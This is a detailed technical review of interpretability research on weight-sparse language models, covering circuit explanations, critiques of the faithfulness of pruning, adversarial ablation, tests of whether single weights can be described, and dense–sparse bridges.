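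As an example with invented numbers, suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that the tokens' combined attention score is 100 times the average, a, and the sink's score is 11. The tokens then get e^(100a) / (e^(100a) + e^11) of the attention. The model answers `]]` if this share is more than half, which happens when a exceeds 0.11.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Share for tokens | Answer |
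|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | 6% | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | over 99% | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 27% | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 82% | `]]` (wrong) |

In the third row, the list still has two opening brackets, but the extra elements make the head divide the brackets' total by 20 instead of 12, and the result falls below the threshold. In the fourth row, the comment adds four tokens, including a bracket. The extra bracket raises the average by more than the other tokens lower it, so the flat list looks nested.

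As described, the string circuit is less vulnerable to long contexts than the bracket circuit. Its answer depends on the sign of the head's output, and spreading attention over more tokens shrinks that output without changing its sign. The bracket circuit compares the size of its signal with a threshold, so shrinking the signal can reverse the answer.

### Two predicted failures

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the model. For the distractor attack, they put a comment reading "Don't get distracted: [" before a flat list, and the model ended the list with `]]`. They don't report how often such comments cause this mistake.

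They tested dilution more systematically, with nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew longer, channel 1249's activation weakened and the unpruned model's performance declined with it. The model began to answer `]` where it should have answered `]]`.

These results support the account more strongly than pruning alone does. Pruning shows only that the circuit can do the task when everything else in the model is fixed at its average. The account also predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and the dilution error appeared in the intact model, where any other mechanism for counting brackets could have corrected it.

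The description also suggests a third kind of failure, in which a list that opened and closed on an earlier line should cause errors. The value channel detects opening brackets, and nothing in the circuit as described subtracts a bracket once it has closed. Channel 1249 would then measure how common opening brackets have been, which matches nesting depth only in some prompts. Gao and colleagues discuss only brackets that never close, so this failure is a prediction.

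The dilution attack also works on dense models of similar capability, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that it isn't specific to weight-sparse training. That conclusion is sound, but the result is weaker evidence that the dense models count brackets by the same steps. Other methods that average over the context would also get weaker as the context grows. A dense model might even choose `]` just because most long lists in its training data were flat.

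Testing the comment attack on dense models would help separate these explanations. A stray bracket should mislead a model that averages brackets, but not one that relies on the length of the list. Gao and colleagues report transfer to dense models only for dilution.

### What the bracket diagram leaves out

The diagram of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because Gao and colleagues simplified it by hand. In the model, the attention layer between the two heads, layer 3, also writes to channel 1249. One of its heads computes essentially the same average as the head in layer 2, and another copies the result layer 2 has already written. The two layers' contributions rise and fall together, both in the task and across the training text, so the researchers concluded that layer 3 mainly amplifies the signal. They removed layer 3 from the circuit and increased layer 2's contribution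 to compensate.

They treated the last MLP layer similarly. The layer reads channel 1079 and helps turn its value into the final scores for the possible answers. The circuit does worse without this layer unless the earlier head writes a larger number to channel 1079.

Rescaling is a powerful tool, but Gao and colleagues warn that it can hide superposition. Suppose layer 3 wrote both the bracket average and separate information about dictionaries. Removing layer 3 and enlarging layer 2's signal might still work well on lists, and the diagram would then not show that the channel has a second use.

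To check for this, they replaced the contribution of layer 3 to channel 1249 with a linear function of layer 2's contribution, and measured the loss on ordinary training text. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. In a similar test of the last MLP layer, a linear replacement raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 when they removed the layer's output.

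The linear replacements thus preserve about four-fifths of the benefit in each case. This is good evidence that the omitted parts mostly repeat or amplify a signal already in the diagram, but about a fifth of what the omitted parts contribute on ordinary text remains unexplained.

Channel 1249 indicates nesting depth less reliably than its label suggests. Gao and colleagues describe a node in this circuit as having three distinct levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. But if the activation is an average over the context, a nested list in a long file can produce the same value as a flat list in a short one, so the levels would match nesting depth consistently only across contexts of similar length. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" in their account of this circuit, but only for the task.

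### Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string

In the third task, some code defines the variable `current` as either an empty set, `set()`, or an empty string, `""`. Several lines later the name appears again, and the model has to continue with `.add`, which puts an item into a set, or `+=`, which extends a string.

Looking back at the first `current` would not give the model the type, because the value comes after the name. The token for the value does carry the type, but the model needs a way to find that token from the second `current`.

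The model seems to solve this by copying information twice. First, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`, which then holds both the variable's name and its type. Later, at the second `current`, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query and attends to the position with a matching key. It copies the type from there to the last token, where the model can use it to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

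This is close to induction, the mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" example, except that the second head retrieves a type. The model uses that type to choose a continuation, which may not have appeared earlier in the code.

Swapping activations between matched prompts would miss the first copying step, since both prompts contain the name `current`. Mean ablation reveals it.

Gao and colleagues say they believe the circuit works this way, based on inspecting it, and they call their diagram a rough schematic. They identify seven attention channels across the two heads. The second head uses three channels to match the name and two to copy the type, but they don't explain how each task is divided among its channels. They also don't report whether these channels keep their roles on ordinary text. For this circuit, they describe removing unnecessary nodes, as they did for all three circuits, but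 they don't describe any rescaling.

The variable's name is also the same in every prompt, so the task can't show whether the model matches names in general or has a mechanism specific to `current`. Code with two variables, one a set and the other a string, would test this, because a head that matches names should retrieve the right type for each. Another test would define `current` as a set and then redefine it as a string. Both values would have the same name, so the head might divide its attention between them unless something else favours the more recent one.

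OpenAI says its partial explanations of the more complicated circuits predict the model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues demonstrate only the two predictions about brackets, and they report no similar test for variables.

### Connections outside the circuits

All three explanations began with a task, which told the researchers what to look for. Gao and colleagues hope people will eventually be able to work without one, by labelling a model's nodes and following the edges between them. So they counted the edges that connect the main parts of each circuit to the rest of the network. The fewer these edges, the easier it should be to trace the circuit without knowing its purpose.

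| Circuit | Main parts | Edges connected to those parts | Tracing it without task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, including the circuit's own 9 | They are optimistic |
| Bracket | 6 channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

Someone starting from the string circuit's four main parts would have to examine and set aside 32 other edges. The edge count for the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, which the researchers removed from their description. Including these adds 1,217 edges, for a total of 1,500.

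How hard a circuit is to explain depends on more than its number of edges. The variable circuit has about 14 edges per part, not many more than the string circuit's 10, yet its explanation is much less complete. Each channel in the string circuit has a role that a person can name, but several channels in the variable circuit share a role, and reading one channel's connections at a time may not reveal what they do together.

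Gao and colleagues found this more often in complex tasks, where a concept could be spread over several nodes that also served other purposes. They suggest that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels where sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. Much wider models might give each concept its own node. Alternatively, a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the model, in which case some of it would remain at any width.

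## A replication that questions the pruned circuits

The explanations of the string, bracket and variable circuits all began with mask pruning, which fixes every node outside the circuit at its average activation. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in a circuit's faithfulness would require some variant of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other prompts.

That test also requires that, when an explanation treats two values of a node inside the circuit as alike, swapping them is harmless. The circuits of Gao and colleagues meet this requirement for only some tasks, because not every node works as a simple on-off signal. For example, some attention keys rise steadily through the text so that a head can attend more to recent tokens, and two values can't represent a steady rise.

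Their defence of mean ablation is that unnatural activations should harm a circuit far more often than they help it. This is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but pruning searches for the nodes that give the lowest loss, so it can find the rare combinations where unnatural activations help. Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, gives evidence that pruning does find them.

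### A circuit for a meaningless task

Drori's small models, trained on simple stories, mostly reproduced the main result of Gao and colleagues, and the circuits looked interpretable. He then checked whether the circuits matched the models they came from. He had reason to doubt that they did, because earlier research on image models had reported good performance from masking a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its performance must have come from the choice of mask.

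In Drori's pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In a nonsense version, he changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so a correct completion would read "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05 (an accuracy above 95%). On the real task, pruning reached a similar loss with about 10 nodes.

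The model presumably represents the gender of a name, but it has no reason to link gender to these two words, and pruning seems to have assembled such a link from side effects. Even in the narrowest sparse model, which has 1,024 channels and two layers, pruning can choose 30 of the 8,192 reads and writes of the residual stream in about 10⁸⁵ ways. The prompts use only ten names, so a circuit has few cases to get right.

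Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. The comparison could also serve as a control, because a circuit of 10 nodes is better evidence of a real mechanism if a meaningless task of the same form needs many more nodes.

### Missing attention and changed roles

One circuit for the real pronoun task used a single attention head. Before pruning, the head's attention at the last token was concentrated on the name. The circuit contained none of the head's queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere, so averaging over the whole prompt picked up little except the name. The circuit explained what the head copies, but it found the name in a different way from the unpruned model.

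Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning, since a node's activation depends on earlier nodes that pruning may have removed. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| A node in the first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| An attention output in the second layer | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
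| An MLP output in the second layer | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the last token |

The change in the first-layer node may be fairly harmless, because a constant shift could turn one pattern into the other and the node would still separate the genders. The changes in the other two nodes are more serious. In the original model, those nodes don't carry the information they supply in the pruned circuit, so they can't have the same function in both.

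### Right answers from the wrong name

Drori's strongest test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun that follows should match the gender of the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

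The full model, with 3,072 channels, was correct 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on reversing the second name. Drori pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule. They appear as a large spike at zero in his histogram, but he doesn't say how many runs it contains.

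The variation between runs is a problem in itself, because a researcher who pruned the model once might have found either rule. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this "circuit non-uniqueness", meaning that different circuits in one model all preserve performance on the same task. Researchers could discover the disagreement by pruning the model several times, but they would need to test the circuits on new prompts to find out which one behaves like the model.

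### How removing parts can create a circuit

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a different way of breaking networks into parts, offered a possible explanation in a comment on Drori's post. They suggested that pruning a large network can remove parts that matter but happen to cancel one another, and so can produce almost any result with very few nodes.

Suppose that three parts of a model add to a score, and that the model answers "her" if the score is positive and "him" if it is negative. Part A adds 2 if the first name is female and subtracts 2 if it is male. Part B adds 3 if the second name is male and subtracts 3 if it is female. Part C does the reverse of B, so the two always cancel:

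| Names | Right answer | A | B | C | Full model | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Leo | her | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| Leo, Mia | him | −2 | −3 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Mia, Rita | her | 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 | −3 (wrong) |
| Leo, Peter | him | −2 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 3 (wrong) |

The full model is right on all four prompts because of A. If pruning uses only the first two prompts, keeping B alone gives a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for A alone. Both circuits have one part, so pruning keeps B because its loss is lower, although B has no net effect on any answer in the full model.

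Mean ablation would give the same wrong result, since each part averages zero over the prompts. A necessity test would not reveal the error either. Removing only B leaves a score of 2 − 3 = −1 on the first prompt, so the model answers "him" and B looks essential. The necessity tests of Gao and colleagues therefore protect less against cancellation than they may seem to.

### Making a weak signal look strong

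Layer normalization can also make a circuit misleadingly small. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so this step enlarges whatever remains.

If ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer and the stream has size 20, dividing by that size gives a signal of 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only two of those nodes and the stream shrinks to size 4, the signal is 2/4, which is also 0.5. The circuit then seems to produce the full signal with a fifth of the nodes. With the divisor frozen at 20, the signal would be only 0.1, and the circuit would need more nodes to reach 0.5.

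Drori tried this by recording the divisors in the original model and using them in the pruned one. As he expected, the circuits became much larger at a given loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but, to his surprise, worse in the one with 1,024.

He thinks freezing the divisors is right in principle but doesn't fully solve the problem. The mixed result could also be partly due to luck. He searched for good pruning settings once for each model and task and used them in all 100 runs, so a poor choice would have affected every run.

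### The limits of Drori's evidence

Drori's conclusion is about the pruning algorithm, and he says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The dilution experiment on the bracket circuit, for instance, doesn't have this weakness, because Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict an error and then observed it in the unpruned model. The evidence for the roles of the two quote neurons on ordinary code also comes from the unpruned model.

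His results may also overstate the problem for the original circuits, because he mainly used zero ablation. He chose it early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, although one commenter had generally seen the opposite. He now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with about 100 more nodes for simple pronoun matching. He doesn't report results of the four tests for circuits found with mean ablation.

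*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) provides further evidence that the wrong parts of a model can score well under zero ablation. On several languages, a comparison set of attention heads in a Llama model kept more accuracy than the proposed circuit when all other heads were set to zero. Yet removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study concludes that a good score under zero ablation can come from removing heads that interfere.

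Drori tried to measure faithfulness better by listing the 20 nodes whose removal most increased the model's loss, then counting how many were in the circuit. Every circuit he checked scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no clear meaning, and he suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still describe the interesting part of the computation.

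He also expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because the method for pruning the graphs doesn't directly search for low loss. This is untested, and unfaithful transcoders could still make the graphs unfaithful.

### Letting an opponent choose what to remove

Instead of replacing activations with zeros or averages, researchers can use activations from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with the pronouns' genders reversed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses this method because zero and mean ablation can produce circuits that reflect compensation for the ablation rather than normal operation. But as Gao and colleagues pointed out, this method misses parts that do the same thing in both prompts.

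The commenter proposed removing different combinations of the parts outside the circuit, instead of removing them all at once. If those parts don't matter, removing any combination of them should do no damage. A test could try random combinations, or use an optimiser, called the adversary, to find the combination that does the most damage.

In the example with parts A, B and C, we can calculate the loss on the two opposite-gender prompts for each test:

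| Parts kept | All others off | Others randomly on or off (average) | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| A | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.31 |
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| A, B and C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With a target of 0.15, B alone passes the ordinary test but fails the adversarial one, because leaving C on and turning A off reduces the score to zero. A alone also fails the adversarial test, because turning on C without B reverses the answer. The method therefore counts parts that cancel each other as important, which makes its circuits larger.

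The pair A and B passes every test in the table, but with C off it would still fail on same-gender prompts. The warning sign is its score of 5 on "Mia, Leo", where the full model scores 2. A test that required the circuit to match the model's output, not just give the right answer, would reject the pair. Adversarial ablation therefore works best with that stricter requirement or with more varied prompts.

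### Splitting weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition uses these tests to choose the parts as well as the circuit. It splits each weight matrix W of a trained model into a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that the model stores in superposition. A second network predicts how important each term is on each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies the term by

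m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the term stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4, any strength from 0.4 to 1. Training rewards low values of g, but the model's output must stay nearly the same whatever r is.

An early version, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), checked on a toy network that inactive parts could be removed in random combinations without much effect. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used random values of r in training and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

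Random values proved too weak for a language model because, with thousands of terms, a random draw is unlikely to hit a rare but damaging combination. The average loss can then be low even when the worst-case loss is very high. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary that adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output differ as much as possible from the original.

Requiring every combination to work also excludes a form of memorisation. A decomposition could have a separate part for each training example, with each part giving exactly the right output when used alone. It would fail this requirement because turning on the parts for other examples would disrupt the output.

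### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to their dense four-layer language model. It found about 10,000 usable parts, of which an average of 205 mattered on each token. They then pruned these parts further for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows that probability for a circuit pruned in the usual way, with everything else off, and for one pruned with random and adversarial ablation:

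| Circuit | All others off | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks better than the model it is meant to explain because pruning removed parts that support other answers. Pruning with random ablation alone left a circuit of 14 parts, and the adversary again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

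However, the six parts form two routes that are also the most prominent in the larger circuit. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. When the researchers removed the last part of the first route from the intact model, the model's top prediction became "his". The small circuit is real but very incomplete, which is a less serious fault than using the wrong name.

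A bracket example gives clearer evidence for adversarial ablation. After "< u , v", the intact model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a handful of parts from the first of the three attention layers involved reduced this to 0.015, so those parts matter. In a 158-part circuit with everything else off, the same removal left the probability at almost 1, wrongly suggesting that they don't. Under adversarial ablation, the removal reduced it to 0.021, close to the intact model's 0.015.

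Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, since few of them use an adversary.

### How strong the adversary should be

An unrestricted adversary would reject good explanations too. Suppose 100 unused parts each add noise to a score, 50 adding +0.1 and 50 adding −0.1. The noise cancels, but an adversary that removed only the negative parts would raise the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text. This restriction may help less when a circuit covers a single prompt, and some of the 150 parts could be there only to guard against noise.

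Their decomposition also fails under prolonged adversarial optimisation. The KL divergence between its output and the original, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The tests on the princess circuits used only four steps. The researchers have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs, but suggest that it should withstand the ablations and edits people would realistically make.

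These results come from a dense model. For weight-sparse models, Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. The sixteenfold difference Gao and colleagues found depends on mean ablation in both kinds of model. A stricter test would probably enlarge both sets of circuits, but not necessarily by the same factor.

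## Whether single weights have readable meanings

Drori's misleading circuits came from searching for a few nodes that could do one task with everything else turned off. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied the same kinds of model without that search. They removed a single weight, left the rest running, and looked for the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions changed. They then tested whether one short description could cover those places.

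The method doesn't start from a task, so it could reveal uses of a weight that a task circuit wouldn't show. Even a sparse model has too many nonzero weights for people to inspect one by one, so a language model writes the descriptions.

### Following one weight

One of the study's example weights, from OpenAI's sparse coding model, connects channel 690 of the residual stream to neuron 1203 in a later MLP layer, so removing it changes the neuron only at tokens where channel 690 isn't zero.

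The researchers ran the model twice on the same Python code, once intact and once with this weight set to zero. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at every token position. The average loss over the whole text changed by 0.00042, which is fairly large for a single weight, since the effects in the study range from above 0.001 to below 0.000001.

Next, they ranked the positions by KL divergence and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of the total. They gave these positions, with eight tokens of context on each side, to the language model Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote a short Python function meant to return "true" wherever the weight matters, along with a one-line summary. They collected 100 attempts for each weight and kept the one that scored best.

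For this weight, the best function returns "true" when the current token is `import` or `from`, and the summary is "Import or From keywords". The function fits the weight better than the summary does, because in the example text the weight matters inside the name `absolute_import`, where `import` isn't a keyword.

### Scoring a description

To score a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function returns "true". If the description is right, this should undo the effect of removing it. They also try restoring the weight only where the function returns "false", which should make no difference.

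The model's loss on this kind of code is about 2.34. If we take that as exact and assume that removing the weight raises the loss, the results for the `import` weight are:

| Where the weight is present | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.34000 |
| Nowhere | 2.34042 |
| Only at `import` and `from` | 2.34000 |
| Everywhere except `import` and `from` | 2.34042 |

Recovery is the share of the weight's total effect that comes back when it is present only where the function returns "true". The inverse is the share that comes back when it is present only where the function returns "false". The score is

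score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Here recovery is 1 and the inverse is 0, so the score is 1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and its function returns "true" on no more than half of the tokens.

Without the limit of one half, a function that always returned "true" would get a perfect score despite explaining nothing. The inverse doesn't prevent this, and it adds little information in the study's worked examples, because recovery and the inverse nearly always add up to 1. A function that covers almost half the text can therefore still pass, although it would explain much less than "the token is `import` or `from`".

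The best of 100 functions might also fit one piece of text by luck, so the researchers split each body of text into 12 slices. They used the first to write and choose the function, the second for a single check on new text, and the other ten for a stricter test. To pass, a weight needs an average score of at least 0.75 over the ten slices, with scores consistent enough to rule out luck. The study doesn't list the `import` weight's scores on these slices.

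### How many weights pass

The researchers sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models. The first, from OpenAI, has about 99% of its weights set to zero. Its training data isn't public, so they used Python code from a public collection instead. Two others came from Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, and were trained on the same simple stories. One of these is dense, and the other has about 98% of its weights set to zero. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is a small dense model trained on general text.

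| Model | Same text | One new slice | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the study had a firmer title, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, and reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new slice. The current abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of the study's results.

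Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model leads by about 8 percentage points on all three tests. The ratio of its score to the dense model's rises from 1.6 on the same text to 1.9 on one new slice and 6.4 on the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that stricter testing widens the gap, but for these two models it increases only the ratio.

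The ratio rises because most of the dense model's apparent successes don't hold up on new text. A function that returns "true" at random on 40% of tokens would restore about 40% of the weight's effect and score about 0.4. The limit on how much text a function may cover keeps any random function's expected score from exceeding 0.5, but the best of 100 attempts can reach 0.75 by chance on one slice. That function's score would tend to fall on new text.

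The weights' scores also depended less on the choice of text in the sparse models than in Pythia-70m. When the researchers switched to a different slice of text, 85% to 90% of the differences between weights' scores persisted in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m.

Weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. Among weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter passed the strict test in the sparse models. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large, and the Pythia-70m sample had none.

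The study also reports that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations if we count the zeros, which do nothing. This is correct but uninformative, because in a model with 99% zeros, 99% of parameters would count as explained even if nobody understood any nonzero weight. Adding the 15% of nonzero weights that passed raises the total only to 99.15%.

### What else could explain the gap

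The ranking of the four models stayed the same at every threshold the researchers tried, with anywhere from 1 to 150 attempts per weight, and when Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-4o wrote the functions. The functions were also about equally long for sparse and dense models. The percentages of interpretable weights are much less certain than the ranking, because they differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, with stronger ones finding more interpretable weights.

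One missing control is a sparse model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Automated descriptions of these features often scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models, especially in the larger models. The features from random models tended to respond to just one or a few tokens and didn't become more complex in later layers.

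This is relevant because most of the functions in the weight study also detect one token or a short list of tokens. Even in an untrained network, a weight with few neighbours might affect only a few tokens, which a language model could easily describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test is harder to pass because it measures effects on predictions. Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random models differed more clearly when they were small. Still, shuffling the nonzero weights of a sparse model and repeating the test would show how much of the 15% depends on training.

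The gap may also come partly from sparse activations. OpenAI's model sets three-quarters of its layers' inputs to zero, and a weight has no effect when its input is zero. This makes each weight's effects easier to describe, whether or not other weights are zero.

Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse activations can make neurons much easier to interpret, even without sparse weights. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to tell active examples from inactive ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 86.6% of the time for their sparsely active model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with equally good predictions and 66.7% for one of equal width. These scores are for neurons, so they aren't comparable to the rates for weights. But they suggest that a model with dense weights and the same activation sparsity as OpenAI's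 would be another useful control.

A dense model that fails the test may still be readable. If it spreads one function over a thousand weights, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the thousand together have a clear purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues used parameter decomposition to look for such groups in a dense model, and understood some of the resulting parts well enough to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to dense models once researchers have found better units than the original weights.

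### From weights to a neuron

Descriptions of single weights can show details of how a neuron works that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, so "detects numbers" would summarise it fairly. It has nine nonzero input weights, and according to their descriptions, some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones.

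A neuron in Drori's sparse model is more complicated. It is most active on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects and sorted them by their descriptions:

| Group | Weights | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs | 6 | "said", "roared" |
| Mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
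| Modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation | 7 | commas, full stops |
| Specific words or patterns | 3 | "as", "called out" |

The weights for speech verbs raise the neuron's activation, and those for mental and modal verbs lower it. This makes sense, since a detector for "said" must not respond to "thought". However, some of these labels didn't pass the test. The modal-verb weight scored only 0.27, but the researchers accepted its label because it fit those of related weights.

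Their explanation of what turns this neuron off is less convincing. The neuron's input is lowest on "is" and "are", and they attribute this largely to the punctuation weights, because these words often come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. But an MLP neuron receives input only from the current position, so a signal present only at a comma can't lower the neuron's input at a later "is" unless attention carries it there.

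The test may also miss the weights responsible. This neuron's value before its nonlinearity averages −2 and falls to about −7 on "is" and "are". The nonlinearity, GELU, turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero. A weight that pushes the value from −2 to −7 therefore has a large effect on the neuron's input but almost none on its output. Removing that weight would barely change the predictions, so the test would find little to describe.

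### When a weight matters and what it does

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The difference shows up in a neuron that combines two signals. Suppose a is 1 inside a list and 0 elsewhere, b is 1 on a digit and 0 elsewhere, and the neuron computes

ReLU(a + b − 1)

The neuron is active only on digits inside lists. Removing either weight changes its output only there, so both weights would get the same description, "a digit inside a list". That description would also fit a weight that passes on a signal for digits inside lists from an earlier layer. We therefore can't tell from the descriptions alone whether this neuron combines "is a digit" with "is inside a list" or repeats a result computed earlier.

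A weight can also have a clear description without being useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the connection from "IN" to "utions" affects predictions only when the current token is "IN". The function "the token is `IN`" would score 1, even though the connection only makes predictions worse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sort weights by how much they change the loss in either direction, so their rates don't separate useful weights from harmful ones.

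It takes a lot of text to tell whether a connection with a small effect helps or hurts overall, because a single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate the net effect for a sample of connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat changes in loss below 0.000001 as noise.

Removing one weight at a time can also miss redundant weights. If either of two weights is enough to support an answer, removing just one may change very little, so this test could miss both, while pruning might keep one of them. To find both, researchers would have to remove weights in combination, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their components.

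The researchers consider their rates a lower bound, because short Python functions can't easily express some meanings. A function can check for the word "said", but it can't easily check whether a phrase refers to a person or test conditions that depend on much earlier text, such as being inside an open string. Better functions would probably explain more weights, but adding the missing controls could show that some of the current rate doesn't reflect what the models learned.

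The new slices also came from the same kind of text as the first, so the study doesn't test whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text. A description based on Python code might fail on another programming language. The authors also want to test larger sparse models that carry out several steps of reasoning, since their results might be specific to these small ones.

They suggest that developers could train models to have more interpretable weights by this measure. That carries a risk similar to the one Drori found with circuit size. Training could favour weights that respond to single tokens, which are easy to describe, and move the harder parts of the computation into combinations of weights that the test doesn't cover.

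## Linking sparse models to dense ones

The sparse models in the previous experiments were trained only on text, so the neuron that detects double quotes need not correspond to any part of a dense model. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models to match an existing dense model layer by layer.

### How bridges work

A bridge translates between the residual streams of the two models. There is one before every attention layer and every MLP. If d is the dense model's stream at that point and s is the sparse model's, the bridge has an encoder and a decoder:

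estimate of s = AbsTopK(E d)

estimate of d = D s

E and D are learned matrices (any constant terms are omitted), and AbsTopK keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. This has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, except that the features must also be the channels the sparse model computes with.

The sparse model and the bridges train together on the sum of four losses. One is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Another, the matching loss, is the sum over all bridges of the squared error of both estimates, relative to the size of the vector being estimated.

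A small matching loss doesn't guarantee a good translation, because a slight error in an important direction could change the answer. The other two losses therefore use the translations in hybrid runs. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to a bridge, the encoder translates the stream, and the sparse model finishes. The other kind starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. Both losses measure the KL divergence between the final probabilities and those of the intact dense model.

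Each hybrid run switches between models only once. A four-layer model has eight sublayers (four attention layers and four MLPs), and each could come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. One switch in each direction at each bridge gives only 16 runs. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, would have about 17 million mixtures and 48 single-switch runs. Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train on every mixture, and they describe the single switches as a first-order approximation.

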